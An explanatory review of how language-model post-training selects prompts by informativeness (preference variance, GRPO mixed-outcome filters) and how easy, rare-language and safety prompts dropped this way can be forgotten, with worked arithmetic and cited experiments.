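# Easy, rare and safety-critical prompts left out when training prompts are selected for informativeness

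## What is informativeness-driven selection, and which prompts does it pass over?

Informativeness-driven selection means choosing prompts for training a language model by a score meant to predict how much the model will learn from each one. A prompt is the text a model has to answer, such as a question or an instruction. Developers usually have many more prompts than they can use, so they use the score to decide which ones to spend annotators' time or computing power on. Low-scoring prompts include everyday requests that the model already answers well, requests in languages or specialist fields that make up a small part of the pool, and dangerous requests that the model already refuses. The score does not measure what abilities the model might lose if these prompts were left out of training.

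### Preference labels, DPO and GRPO

Selection comes late in a model's development. By then the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and has usually been trained to imitate sample answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The next stage trains it on judgements of answers, and those judgements come from two sources.

One is the preference label. An annotator, either a person or another model, marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, which gives a preference pair. Developers can fit a reward model to many such pairs. The reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, the language model being trained, to produce responses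 with high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and treats β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward, where π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage and β is a constant. It trains the policy to give the preferred response in each pair the higher reward.

The other source of judgement is a program that checks whether an answer is correct, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The most common RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of G responses, called rollouts, where G is commonly eight. The share of correct rollouts is the prompt's pass rate, p. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes rollouts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative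 result less likely. When all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero, so the prompt gives no reward gradient with which to update the model's parameters. This is called a zero-variance prompt.

### What selection saves

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, call human preference data a "costly bottleneck". Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, add that the expense is worst in low-resource and expert domains. Prompt pools also contain few prompts from these domains, even before selection.

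In RLVR, checking an answer takes very little compute compared with generating rollouts. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, describe rollouts as the largest use of compute in a GRPO step. They put zero-variance groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward, at about half of a uniformly sampled batch. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, found that before training, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B got either none or all of eight attempts right on 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics prompts. Training with uniform sampling raised held-out accuracy from 37.5% to 41.6%. Koyluoglu's selector, which steered rollouts toward more informative prompts, reached 42.9% without extra rollouts, a gain about a third larger.

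In theory, selection can also pick up a rare prompt that random sampling would miss. Das and colleagues construct a pool of N prompts in which all but one provide the same information about the reward, and the last depends on something that can't be learned from the others. A developer who labels far fewer than N prompts at random will almost certainly miss the odd one, and the resulting reward model will rank that prompt's two responses in the wrong order. The algorithm Das and colleagues propose requests labels where the reward model is most uncertain, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T as the number of labels T grows. Whether selection neglects rare prompts therefore depends a lot on how it scores them.

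### Labelling, training and discarding are separate decisions

The word "selection" covers at least three decisions, and they have different consequences for a prompt that loses out.

When people or expensive models supply the judgements, the prompts are chosen before labelling, so a prompt that isn't chosen never enters the preference data. Not every active-learning method drops prompts. Melikidze and colleagues keep every prompt in the pool and choose which two responses to compare for each. They match their baselines with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

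Choosing which prompts to train on matters most when scoring a rollout takes little compute but generating one takes a lot. Some developers filter the pool once, before training. Others predict at each step which prompts will give mixed results. Koyluoglu's selector, for example, sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right, then draws mostly from the bins whose rewards currently vary most. It never removes a bin, and its estimate for a bin it hasn't drawn from recently grows more uncertain until it tries that bin again.

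DAPO, a widely copied variant of GRPO, decides which groups to discard after sampling. It generates the rollouts, discards the unanimous groups and generates more until the batch is full. Okonkwo and colleagues counted 2.4 to 2.9 times as many rollouts as under plain GRPO. Discarding these groups takes little away from easy prompts. A unanimous group has no reward gradient to contribute, and Okonkwo and colleagues prove that discarding it leaves the training objective unchanged apart from the size of the step. Their analysis does not include a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the policy. Where a developer uses one, discarding a unanimous group also removes that group's penalty. The prompt stays in the pool, so if the model later gets it wrong once in eight tries, training resumes on it.

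Prompts that are permanently removed cannot return to training this way. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the distinct queries moved from zero variance to some variance during a single run, so a prompt's status at filtering is a poor guide to its status a few hundred steps later.

### Three scores

Response entropy is the simplest score. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to pick prompts for DPO labelling:

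H(x) = −E[log π(y|x)] ≈ −(1/N) Σₙ log π(yₙ|x),

where the sum runs over N responses sampled from the policy. If the policy gives nearly the same answer every time, the score is low. Entropy reacts to wording as much as to substance, however. Ten differently phrased versions of one good answer score high, and because the log-probability of a response adds up over its tokens, long answers score higher than short ones.

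Preference variance, or PVar, comes closer to what DPO uses. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, define it as

PVar(x) = Var[σ(r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ))],

taken over pairs of responses that the policy generates. In practice they sample five responses per prompt and let an outside reward model supply r. PVar is zero when the reward model rates every response alike, and it cannot exceed 0.25. Their own illustration contrasts "Are you an AI assistant?", where all the answers are minor variations on yes, with a request for help in hacking a computer, where the answers run from compliance to refusal.

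They found that training on high-PVar prompts raised scores on chat benchmarks, and they offer a theorem to explain it:

‖∇L_DPO(x)‖ ≤ C · PVar(x)^(1/3).

The left side is the size of the DPO gradient for the prompt. C grows with β, with response length and with how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. The proof splits response pairs by whether their predicted preference is within a threshold c of one half. Pairs within the threshold contribute at most an amount proportional to c. The remaining pairs are few when the variance is small, and they contribute at most an amount proportional to PVar/c². Choosing c to minimize the sum of these two bounds gives the cube root of PVar.

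The bound is loose. Cutting PVar to an eighth only halves the ceiling on the gradient, and a high PVar does not guarantee a large gradient, because the theorem gives no lower limit. At the start of DPO, the policy equals its frozen copy, so its implied rewards and its own PVar are all zero, yet labelled pairs still produce a gradient. The theorem therefore seems to need labels that agree with the policy's own preferences. Guo and colleagues give a second version for PVar measured with an outside reward model, which adds three error terms inside the cube root: disagreement between the policy's implied reward and the reward model, the reward model's own mistakes, and the policy's drift since the measurement. When those errors are large, a low measured PVar does not guarantee a small gradient.

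RLVR mostly uses a cruder test, the mixed-outcome filter. It keeps a prompt if at least one rollout was right and at least one was wrong. With pass rate p and G independent rollouts, the chance of that is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With eight rollouts, the chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect answers is 99% at p = 0.5 and 15% at p = 0.98. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sums this probability over a real pool of 1,023 prompts and estimates that about 516 would contribute anything in one pass. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reports that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, 44% of groups are unanimous at G = 8 and 17% at G = 64.

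The mix of discarded prompts changes with the model. In the runs of *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters lost 61% of its groups because every answer was wrong and only 5% because every answer was right. Larger models lost a growing share because every answer was right, so more of the discarded prompts were ones the model could already solve. Bay and Yearick caution that a unanimous group "does not mean that the prompt is unimportant".

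### GRPO already down-weights easy and very hard prompts

Even without a filter, GRPO does not treat prompts equally. Suppose k of the G rollouts are right. The rewards then have standard deviation s = √(k(G − k))/G. Each right rollout gets the advantage (1 − k/G)/s and each wrong one −(k/G)/s. Adding up the contributions, Bay and Yearick show that the update for the prompt is exactly

s × (average direction of the right answers − average direction of the wrong answers).

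As the group grows, s tends to √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for a prompt the model solves half the time, 0.14 at a pass rate of 0.98 or 0.02, and 0.10 at 0.99. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, had earlier derived the same weight from GRPO's objective.

Some papers say the opposite, that GRPO favours very easy and very hard prompts with weight 1/√(p(1 − p)). Both statements are correct because they use different baselines. The gradient of the pass rate equals p(1 − p) times the right-minus-wrong contrast, so GRPO's update of √(p(1 − p)) times the contrast equals that gradient divided by √(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore gives very easy and very hard prompts less weight than a method that weights the contrast equally for every prompt, but more than Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation and weights the contrast by p(1 − p). For large groups on Big-Math, Bay and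 Yearick calculate that prompts with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 get 24.7% of the gradient under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO.

Li and colleagues regard the weight as a defect. They argue that a model that answers a question correctly nine times in ten still makes mistakes on it and should keep improving. When they removed the weight in a mathematics training run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, more questions reached a perfect pass rate, and they reached it sooner. *MCPO* (2026) makes a related criticism of the weighting and reports a separate problem, drift on prompts the model had mastered.

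### How hard real recipes filter

Many published recipes filter out much more than unanimous groups. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that many models restrict RL training to problems the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time, and lists Phi-4, INTELLECT-2 and MiMo among those using some form of difficulty filter.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a large open model family, describes sampling eight rollouts per prompt from the starting checkpoint and removing prompts with a pass rate above 62.5%, which means six or more right answers out of eight. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) uses five rollouts per prompt and keeps prompts with pass rates above 0 and up to 0.8, or up to 0.4 for instruction following. Outside strictly checkable tasks, *QUBRIC* (2026) uses a language model to grade answers against rubrics and keeps only query-rubric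 pairs with pass rates of 20 to 50%. Its ablation suggests that the exact band matters only somewhat. Moving the band to 40–60% lowered the score on hard chat prompts by 0.9 points and raised the score on a legal benchmark by 1.6.

Other methods remove prompts during training. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) trains Qwen3-4B on mathematics with eight rollouts per prompt. It uses a prompt only when at least half of the rollouts are wrong, and permanently removes the prompt once more than 80% of them fall in the top-reward set. The stated reason is to save rollouts. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) trains a web-search agent with a modified GRPO and, at the end of each epoch, removes every prompt with a solve rate of at least 90%.

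Both rules define success more loosely than the word "mastered" suggests. ReNCE's pseudocode builds the top-reward set from the highest-scoring answers in each group, so eight equally wrong answers also give a ratio of 1, and the rule, read literally, would remove the prompt as mastered. Zhang and Stratos clearly intend the rule for easy prompts, and their code may handle this case separately. The Fathom formula counts a rollout as solved when its reward is above zero. If that means the total reward, a well-formatted wrong answer counts as solved, because format alone earns a tenth of the points.

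### A worked example

The following example uses an invented pool of 10,000 prompts in four groups, but the arithmetic is exact. The small groups are realistic, since safety prompts make up 5.9% of the 200,000 prompts in the DPO data for the Olmo 3 reasoning model, and the one multilingual source makes up 2.0%. The policy generates eight rollouts per prompt, and a checker marks each answer as acceptable or not. The mixed-outcome filter then keeps only the prompts that received both acceptable and unacceptable answers.

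| Group | Pass rate | Prompts in pool | Share of pool | Chance of a mixed group | Expected number kept | Share of kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.98 | 6,000 | 60% | 14.9% | 895 | 22% |
| Hard | 0.50 | 3,000 | 30% | 99.2% | 2,977 | 75% |
| Rare-language | 0.02 | 600 | 6% | 14.9% | 90 | 2% |
| Safety | 0.99 | 400 | 4% | 7.7% | 31 | 0.8% |

About 3,992 prompts remain after selection, three-quarters of them from the hard group. The share of safety prompts falls from 4% to less than 1%. GRPO's weighting then increases the hard group's influence further. An everyday prompt that remains usually has seven right answers and one wrong, which gives it a weight of 0.33, compared with about 0.47 for a typical hard prompt. If the right-minus-wrong contrast has the same length for every prompt, hard prompts contribute roughly 80% of the total update, everyday prompts 17%, rare prompts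 1.7% and safety prompts 0.6%.

Plain GRPO with no filter would divide its reward gradient in the same proportions, because unanimous groups contribute nothing whether or not they are filtered out. DAPO-style filtering changes how many informative prompts each step contains. If prompts were instead removed permanently at ReNCE's threshold of seven or eight right answers, one pass over the same pool would eliminate about 5,938 of the 6,000 everyday prompts and 399 of the 400 safety prompts, but only 105 of the 3,000 hard ones. Fathom's threshold of 0.9 would remove fewer prompts, since only a perfect score reaches it with eight rollouts, but one pass would still remove about 5,105 everyday and 369 safety prompts.

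### Why each group drops out

The three neglected groups lose their places for different reasons, which is why a single repair is unlikely to serve them all.

Everyday prompts drop out because the model already solves them. The score is accurate here, since when all eight answers are good, there is no bad answer to train the model away from. The mixed-outcome filter still keeps prompts on which the model occasionally slips, and those 895 mixed groups continue to provide corrections. A cap on the pass rate removes these groups.

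Rare-language prompts make up only 600 of the 10,000 prompts before selection, and the score then underrates them. The model has more to learn from them than from any others in the pool, but eight wrong answers give GRPO nothing to compare, and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.02 usually gets eight wrong answers, just like one with a pass rate of zero. Difficulty labels are also unstable. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, the difficulty filter flagged 404 of the 1,023 prompts under at least one of five random seeds but only 218 under all five. With preference data, the weakness is in the reward model. If it cannot tell good responses from bad ones in a language that was rare in its training data, it may rate every response alike, giving a low PVar to a prompt on which the policy badly needs correcting. An uncertainty score like that of Das and colleagues could instead favour such prompts.

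Safety prompts can look as if the model has already learned them. Guo and colleagues' hacking request has a high PVar only while the model sometimes helps and sometimes refuses. Once it refuses every time, its responses resemble one another and the prompt scores about as low as "Are you an AI assistant?". Eight rollouts are also too few to establish that the behaviour is reliable. A model that mishandles a request once in a hundred times will handle all eight correctly 92% of the time, and one that fails once in twenty will still do so 66% of the time. A pass-rate threshold treats all prompts alike, although that error rate might be tolerable for a recipe or a homework question but not for a request where one bad answer can do serious harm.

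## Why can a prompt with nothing left to teach get worse when it is left out?

GRPO gets no gradient from a prompt when every rollout for it is correct, but the model can still get worse at that prompt if it is left out, because all prompts share the same parameters. An update that improves the model's answers to one question also shifts the probabilities of its answers to every other question, and some of those shifts make the answers worse. If the prompt is no longer in the pool, the decline can't be detected or corrected during training.

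### How a step on one prompt changes another

Suppose the model takes one gradient step on prompt A with learning rate η. The parameters change by −η∇L_A, where L_A is the loss on A. To first order, the loss on another prompt B then changes by

ΔL_B ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the step on A also helps B, but if they point in opposing directions, the step makes B worse. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, derive this for a set of questions the model has mastered and a set it is still learning. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) works out the same interaction for single tokens. The formula is accurate only for small steps, and the gradients change during training.

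Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give the version for reinforcement learning. After an update on response y to prompt x, the log-probability of response y′ to prompt x′ changes by about

η · A(x, y) · [∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′)],

where A is the advantage, the amount by which y's reward beats its baseline. In a batch, these effects add up over all the rollouts. The rollouts for x′ itself matter most to its own fate. A correct rollout of x′ with a positive advantage always raises its own log-probability, because the dot product of a gradient with itself is a squared length. When all the rollouts for x′ are correct, their advantages are zero and these terms vanish. Only the effects of other prompts remain, and the objective does nothing to make them helpful.

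This is true whether or not the mastered prompt is in the batch. Keeping it in the pool helps only once its pass rate has slipped enough for errors to appear. At a pass rate of 0.9, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one error 57% of the time.

The more reliably a model answers a prompt, the longer harmful updates take to show up as wrong answers. As the previous section explained, the gradient of the pass rate p is p(1 − p) times the right-minus-wrong contrast, so the same update moves p very little when p is close to 1. The log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), are easier to follow because the factor p(1 − p) cancels in their gradient. A drop of one unit in the log-odds takes a pass rate of 0.5 down to 0.27 and 0.9 down to 0.77, but 0.99 only down to 0.973. Four such drops would take 0.99 to 0.64. The log-odds of a very reliable prompt can therefore fall some way before its pass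 rate drops much, and eight rollouts will usually show nothing wrong during that decline.

### When the gradients oppose each other

With supervised or preference losses, leaving out the easy examples can make the harm unavoidable. Take a pool in which a share w of the examples is easy, with average loss L_E, and the rest are hard, with average loss L_H. If training has converged on the whole pool, the gradients cancel:

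w∇L_E + (1 − w)∇L_H = 0.

When training on a mix of easy and hard prompts has converged, the gradients from the two groups cancel. Unless both are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions, so a further small step on the hard prompts alone must raise the average loss on the easy ones. Real training runs stop before convergence and often add new prompts, so the two gradients usually oppose each other only partly.

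Yang and colleagues measured this effect in supervised fine-tuning. They tested five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from four datasets, then trained each model only on the questions it had got wrong. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the dot product between the mastered questions and the training questions was negative. On questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, Qwen2.5-7B learned 127 of the 454 it had got wrong but lost 193 of the 1,101 it had got right, a net loss of 66 correct answers.

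They also ranked the mastered questions that had negative dot products. For the same model and exam, the model lost 36% of the most strongly negative third and 0.9% of the least negative third. This fits the formula, but it isn't clean evidence about gradient direction, because the size of a dot product also depends on the length of the gradients. A question usually has a longer gradient when the model gave its answer a lower probability, and some of the difference may arise because the model loses those questions more easily.

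Nguyen and colleagues looked for interference in RLVR on mathematics. They stored four answers per training prompt from the untrained model and tracked how likely the model was to produce them as training went on. The correct answers became less likely, even though average accuracy rose. The model was moving away from those particular solutions, but it may still have been able to solve the problems in another way.

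Their result on clipping is more relevant to prompts that are left out. Clipping is the standard GRPO safeguard that limits how far one update can push the probability of a sampled token. Violations of the limit stayed stable in the training batch but grew steadily on the stored answers. Clipping only acts on responses in the batch, so it does not directly protect the other prompts.

In the same study, however, interference fell when Nguyen and colleagues used a method that stops training on problems the model's single most likely answer already solves. The method also adds a penalty for losing the starting model's answers, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. It does suggest that dropping solved prompts can be safe when something else preserves those answers.

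The prompts a model trains on can also affect its accuracy on those left out. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes RLVR runs that each used a single mathematics problem, with ten problems from each difficulty level. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Training on many of the hard problems sharply reduced it, sometimes below the starting model's level. The few rewarded answers to those hard problems were often right by accident. In one geometry problem, for example, the model output the correct number with no working, and the checker rewarded it. A selection rule that moves toward harder prompts as the model improves may therefore select the updates most likely to reduce accuracy on other prompts.

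*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) compares the gradients of correct and incorrect rollouts, within one prompt and across the batch, to find out why some problems never improve. It reports little interference, but it doesn't measure the effect of many updates on a mastered prompt outside the batch.

### Mastered prompts slip, but some slips are luck

*MCPO* measures drift on mastered prompts most directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with the filter for unanimous groups switched off, using batches of 128 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt. At each step they recorded which prompts the model had answered correctly all 16 times. After the next update they sampled new answers to those prompts, only to measure accuracy. Mastered prompts grew to about a quarter of the batch, and accuracy on them one step later was consistently about 95%.

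Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, waited longer before rechecking mastered prompts. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles images as well as text, with ReMind, which periodically brings mastered prompts back into the batch. In 269 of 1,275 such reviews (21%), the model gave a mix of right and wrong answers in eight rollouts.

Both numbers could reflect forgetting, but neither proves it. The researchers picked these prompts because the model had just scored perfectly on them, and some perfect scores are lucky, so the average will fall on a second test even if the model hasn't changed. This effect is called regression to the mean. A model with a constant true pass rate of 0.97 on a prompt will fail at least one of eight rollouts 22% of the time, almost exactly the rate Qin and colleagues found.

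The *MCPO* figure has the same problem. If true pass rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, prompts with 16 right answers out of 16 would have an average true pass rate of 17/18, or 94.4%, before any update. In practice, *MCPO* reports, pass rates bunch near 0 and 1. If they followed the arcsine distribution, a standard U-shaped spread, the expected average would be 97.1%, and about two points of the drop would be due to the update. With stronger bunching, the update would account for more. Sampling the same prompts twice before the update would have shown how much of the drop would have appeared without it.

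Under the same two assumptions, 47% and 29% of mastered prompts in the ReMind reviews would fail a second test of eight rollouts even if the model had forgotten nothing. Both figures are above the observed 21%. Prompts that failed went back into the queue, so the review records also contain repeats, which bias the sample toward unstable prompts. The other 1,006 reviews were all correct, so no prompt had collapsed to eight wrong answers.

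A longer check in the same study is no more conclusive. Qin and colleagues took the prompts that had passed review by step 200 and tested them at a later checkpoint of an ordinary GRPO run. The model failed at least one of 16 attempts on 15.3% of these prompts, but a constant pass rate of 0.99 would give 14.9%, so the failures may not mean that the model had got worse.

Some drops are too large to be luck. *ReSI-Math* (2026) describes RLVR on one problem at a time with an 8-billion-parameter model. Retraining on one problem raised the model's score on that problem from 11 of 16 to 16 of 16, but lowered its score on a family of related problems it had mastered from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64. A model with a true pass rate below 0.93 would have less than a 1% chance of scoring 64 of 64, and at 0.93 or above, a score of 23 of 64 is practically impossible. Interference can therefore be severe, though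 training on a single problem is an extreme schedule, and ordinary batches average over many problems.

### Reviewing the same prompts now or later

Comparing two training arms that start with the same prompts avoids the problem of lucky scores. Qin and colleagues did this from a single checkpoint, starting to review a set of mastered prompts either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They then measured the share of prompts that the model still got right 16 times out of 16.

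With a 20-step delay, retention was lower during most of the wait and improved once the prompts came back. The gap between immediate and delayed review at the same training step grew with the delay. Chance differences in which prompts were chosen can't produce this pattern, because they affect both arms equally.

The result could still mean either that the model got worse on the neglected prompts or that it got better on the reviewed ones. A model with a pass rate of 0.97 on a prompt still sometimes fails, and every review that catches an error gives GRPO something to learn from. The distinction matters less for deciding which prompts to drop, because either way the model ends up worse on those prompts than if they had stayed in. But the experiment is weaker evidence for forgetting in the strict sense, where the model loses something it had.

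### Separating gains from losses

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, define two quantities that separate learning from loss. Let m(q, t) be the model's true pass rate on prompt q at checkpoint t, and let m*(q, t) be the highest it has reached so far. Then, averaging over prompts,

attained gain = average of m*(q, t) − m(q, 0),

unrecovered loss = average of m*(q, t) − m(q, t).

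The net improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. A prompt whose accuracy rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.6 has an attained gain of 0.7, an unrecovered loss of 0.3 and a net improvement of 0.4. An ordinary accuracy curve shows only the net improvement.

A net gain in accuracy can hide large losses. In a GRPO run on mathematics with Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 23.7% to 34.4%, a net gain of 10.7 points that combined 28.2 points of attained gain with 17.5 points of unrecovered loss.

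Like the review counts, these measures need care because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If a prompt has a constant pass rate of 0.5 and is scored from 160 answers at each of ten checkpoints, its best score will average about six percentage points above the true rate, and all six will appear in both the gain and the loss. Shen and colleagues describe a correction that uses half of the answers to pick the best checkpoint and the other half to score it. The corrected estimate tends to be too low. Where two arms have the same number of checkpoints and answers, the difference between them is also safer to use than either figure alone.

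### The same answers in a different order

Shen and colleagues then tested whether changes in the training data during a GRPO run cause forgetting by themselves. The data change as the model improves, because different prompts supply the gradient and the model writes its answers differently.

The researchers ran GRPO and saved the correct answers that had earned a positive advantage, which are those from groups that also contained incorrect answers. They then trained copies of the starting model on these answers with supervised fine-tuning, in a single pass. One copy was trained on the answers in the order GRPO had produced them, and another on the same answers shuffled. All other settings were the same, so only the order could make a difference.

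The table gives results on held-out problems, in percentage points, with the original order first and the shuffled order second. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment that also kept the answers from all-correct groups.

| Task and model | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Final accuracy | Unrecovered loss, all-correct groups kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0 / 48.6 | 9.5 / 7.2 | 51.0 / 47.9 | 8.7 / 6.3 |
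| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 / 14.0 | 7.9 / 3.6 | 23.2 / 26.0 | 8.1 / 3.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 16.5 / 14.3 | 7.3 / 4.4 | 21.5 / 22.2 | 8.7 / 5.0 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 28.4 / 25.4 | 4.7 / 2.9 | 66.1 / 64.8 | 4.6 / 2.7 |
| Coding, Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8 / 37.5 | 12.4 / 4.3 | 53.2 / 57.0 | 12.5 / 4.1 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.8 / 33.4 | 7.3 / 2.8 | 61.7 / 62.8 | 7.3 / 2.8 |

The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six settings, and more than twice as much in the last one. It also produced a higher attained gain in all six. In two settings the extra gain outweighed the extra loss and final accuracy was higher, so a training order that forgets more isn't always worse overall. With the original order, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts was lower in five of the six settings.

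The training loss in one coding run supports the same conclusion. Both copies of Llama-3.2-3B fitted the current batch about equally well. On answers from earlier batches, the shuffled copy's loss kept falling, while the ordered copy's loss levelled off and then rose slowly, which shows that the ordered copy was losing its fit to answers it had already trained on.

Keeping the answers to mastered prompts in training left the gap between the two orders about the same size, as the last column shows. If the gap came only from those prompts dropping out, this should have closed much of it. Shen and colleagues conclude that forgetting doesn't arise solely because mastered prompts stop supplying a signal. Even when the all-correct groups stay in, hard prompts still arrive late, because they contribute no successes until the model first solves them, and the style of the answers still shifts over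 the run.

The conclusion is plausible but needs a clean replication, because the repeat experiment may partly duplicate the original. For Qwen3-1.7B on coding, all ten published figures are identical to the decimal in the two versions, and several figures for the other models differ by only 0.1 or 0.2. Separate training runs on different data would hardly ever agree so closely.

### The prompts most at risk

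Most of the losses fall on prompts that were not easy from the start. Qin and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 700 validation problems before and after training. On the 87 problems that the starting model solved more than 90% of the time, average accuracy under plain GRPO went from 98.1% to 97.8%. Of the 292 problems it had solved at least once but less than half the time, 11% had no correct answers after training, even though the group as a whole improved a great deal.

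Similarly, in Shen and colleagues' GRPO runs on mathematics and coding with Qwen2.5-3B, unrecovered loss was largest on problems the starting model solved 10 to 25% of the time. On the logic puzzles, it was largest on problems the starting model never solved. The log-odds arithmetic would suggest this, since a newly acquired skill can't weaken much before its pass rate drops.

Most of these problems were held out, so the losses show damage to a skill rather than to performance on a particular dropped prompt. Shen and colleagues also checked the training prompts and found that unrecovered loss grew over the run on a sample of 500 mathematics prompts but stayed small on the 320 coding prompts. The riskiest prompts for a selection rule to remove are probably those the model mastered recently. A filter that permanently drops a prompt the first time the model solves it in all eight attempts will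 remove many of these.

### From reasoning tasks to preference labels

All the measurements of forgetting so far come from RLVR or supervised fine-tuning, on tasks where a program or an answer key determines what is correct. The gradient formula applies to any loss, including those used for DPO and reward models. But the measurements don't establish whether the damage is as large with preference labels, so applying them there requires some assumptions.

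The harm from leaving out an easy example depends partly on what the example contributes when it stays in. For a preference pair, let d be the policy's implied reward for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one. The DPO gradient for the pair is scaled by β(1 − σ(d)). The term 1 − σ(d) is 0.5 when d is 0 and about 0.05 when d is 3, and it never reaches zero. An easy pair therefore still produces a small gradient each time it is used, and the gradient grows if the model starts to get worse on that pair. In GRPO, a mastered prompt produces no such gradient until one of the model's sampled responses fails. This suggests that dropping easy pairs from DPO removes more protection against forgetting than dropping mastered prompts from GRPO.

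The leftover gradient isn't always useful, though. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, reports that the factor often doesn't shrink the gradient enough when the rejected response is already very unlikely, so what remains can be large and noisy. Some easy pairs may therefore disturb training as well as protect what the model has learned.

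Another assumption is that the model handles the omitted prompts well. A checker has confirmed this for mastered prompts in RLVR, but the model's answers to a low-PVar prompt may be similar to each other and all bad. Leaving out a low-PVar prompt can therefore leave a fault uncorrected, as well as allow good behaviour to drift.

It is also unclear how strongly gradients from different kinds of prompt interact outside mathematics and code. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) offers some evidence that they interact. In its experiments, training a model with reinforcement learning on chat and then on mathematics, or in the reverse order, typically lowered performance in the first domain. Chat suffered more from later mathematics training than mathematics did from later chat training. If that holds more widely, ordinary conversation may be more fragile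 than mathematics.

Preference training causes forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) measures many capabilities of models trained on legal material and reports an average decline of around 4% after GRPO and a similar one after DPO. But it compares each trained model with the same model before training, so the decline includes all the effects of specialising in law. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the decline came from leaving out easy prompts.

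## Do models trained on the most informative prompts get worse at ordinary requests?

Preference training often makes a model lose some of its earlier abilities, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Published experiments do not show that this loss is consistently larger when prompts are chosen for informativeness than when they are chosen at random. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, trace the term to a 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. They measure the tax as a model's average score on general benchmarks before preference training minus its average afterwards.

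### A tenth of the prompts against all of them

Guo and colleagues, who proposed selecting prompts by preference variance (PVar), report that training on a tenth of the data can work better than training on all of it. They ranked the prompts in UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 varied requests, by PVar and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO for two epochs on either the top 10% or the full set. They describe the labels as human, but an AI model produced UltraFeedback's ratings, so this is evidence about AI preference labels.

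They scored the models on two chat benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 general instructions, and Arena-Hard has difficult prompts that call for reasoning and knowledge. In both, GPT-4-Turbo compares each model's answer with a reference answer, and the win rate is how often it prefers the model's answer.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Same, corrected for answer length | Arena-Hard win rate |
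|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.3% |
| Top 10% by PVar | 37.0% | 34.3% | 30.3% |
| Full set | 36.4% | 32.5% | 28.8% |

The top tenth scores 0.6 to 1.8 points higher. Guo and colleagues put the standard error of their scores at 1 to 2 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 1.4 to 2.8 points, and all three margins could be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that the other 90% of the labels added little to these scores.

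Their experiments with half the data are more convincing because the effect was always in the same direction. They trained two models on each of two datasets, using the half with the highest PVar, the half with the lowest, or a random half. Models trained on the highest-PVar half beat those trained on a random half in all four cases, by 0.2 to 3.4 points on the length-corrected score and by 1.2 to 2.4 on Arena-Hard.

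Training on the half of the prompts that PVar ranks lowest also worked surprisingly well. On UltraFeedback, it raised Llama's length-corrected score from 24.8% to 34.8%, a gain of 10.0 points. The top half raised it to 36.2%, a gain of 11.4 points.

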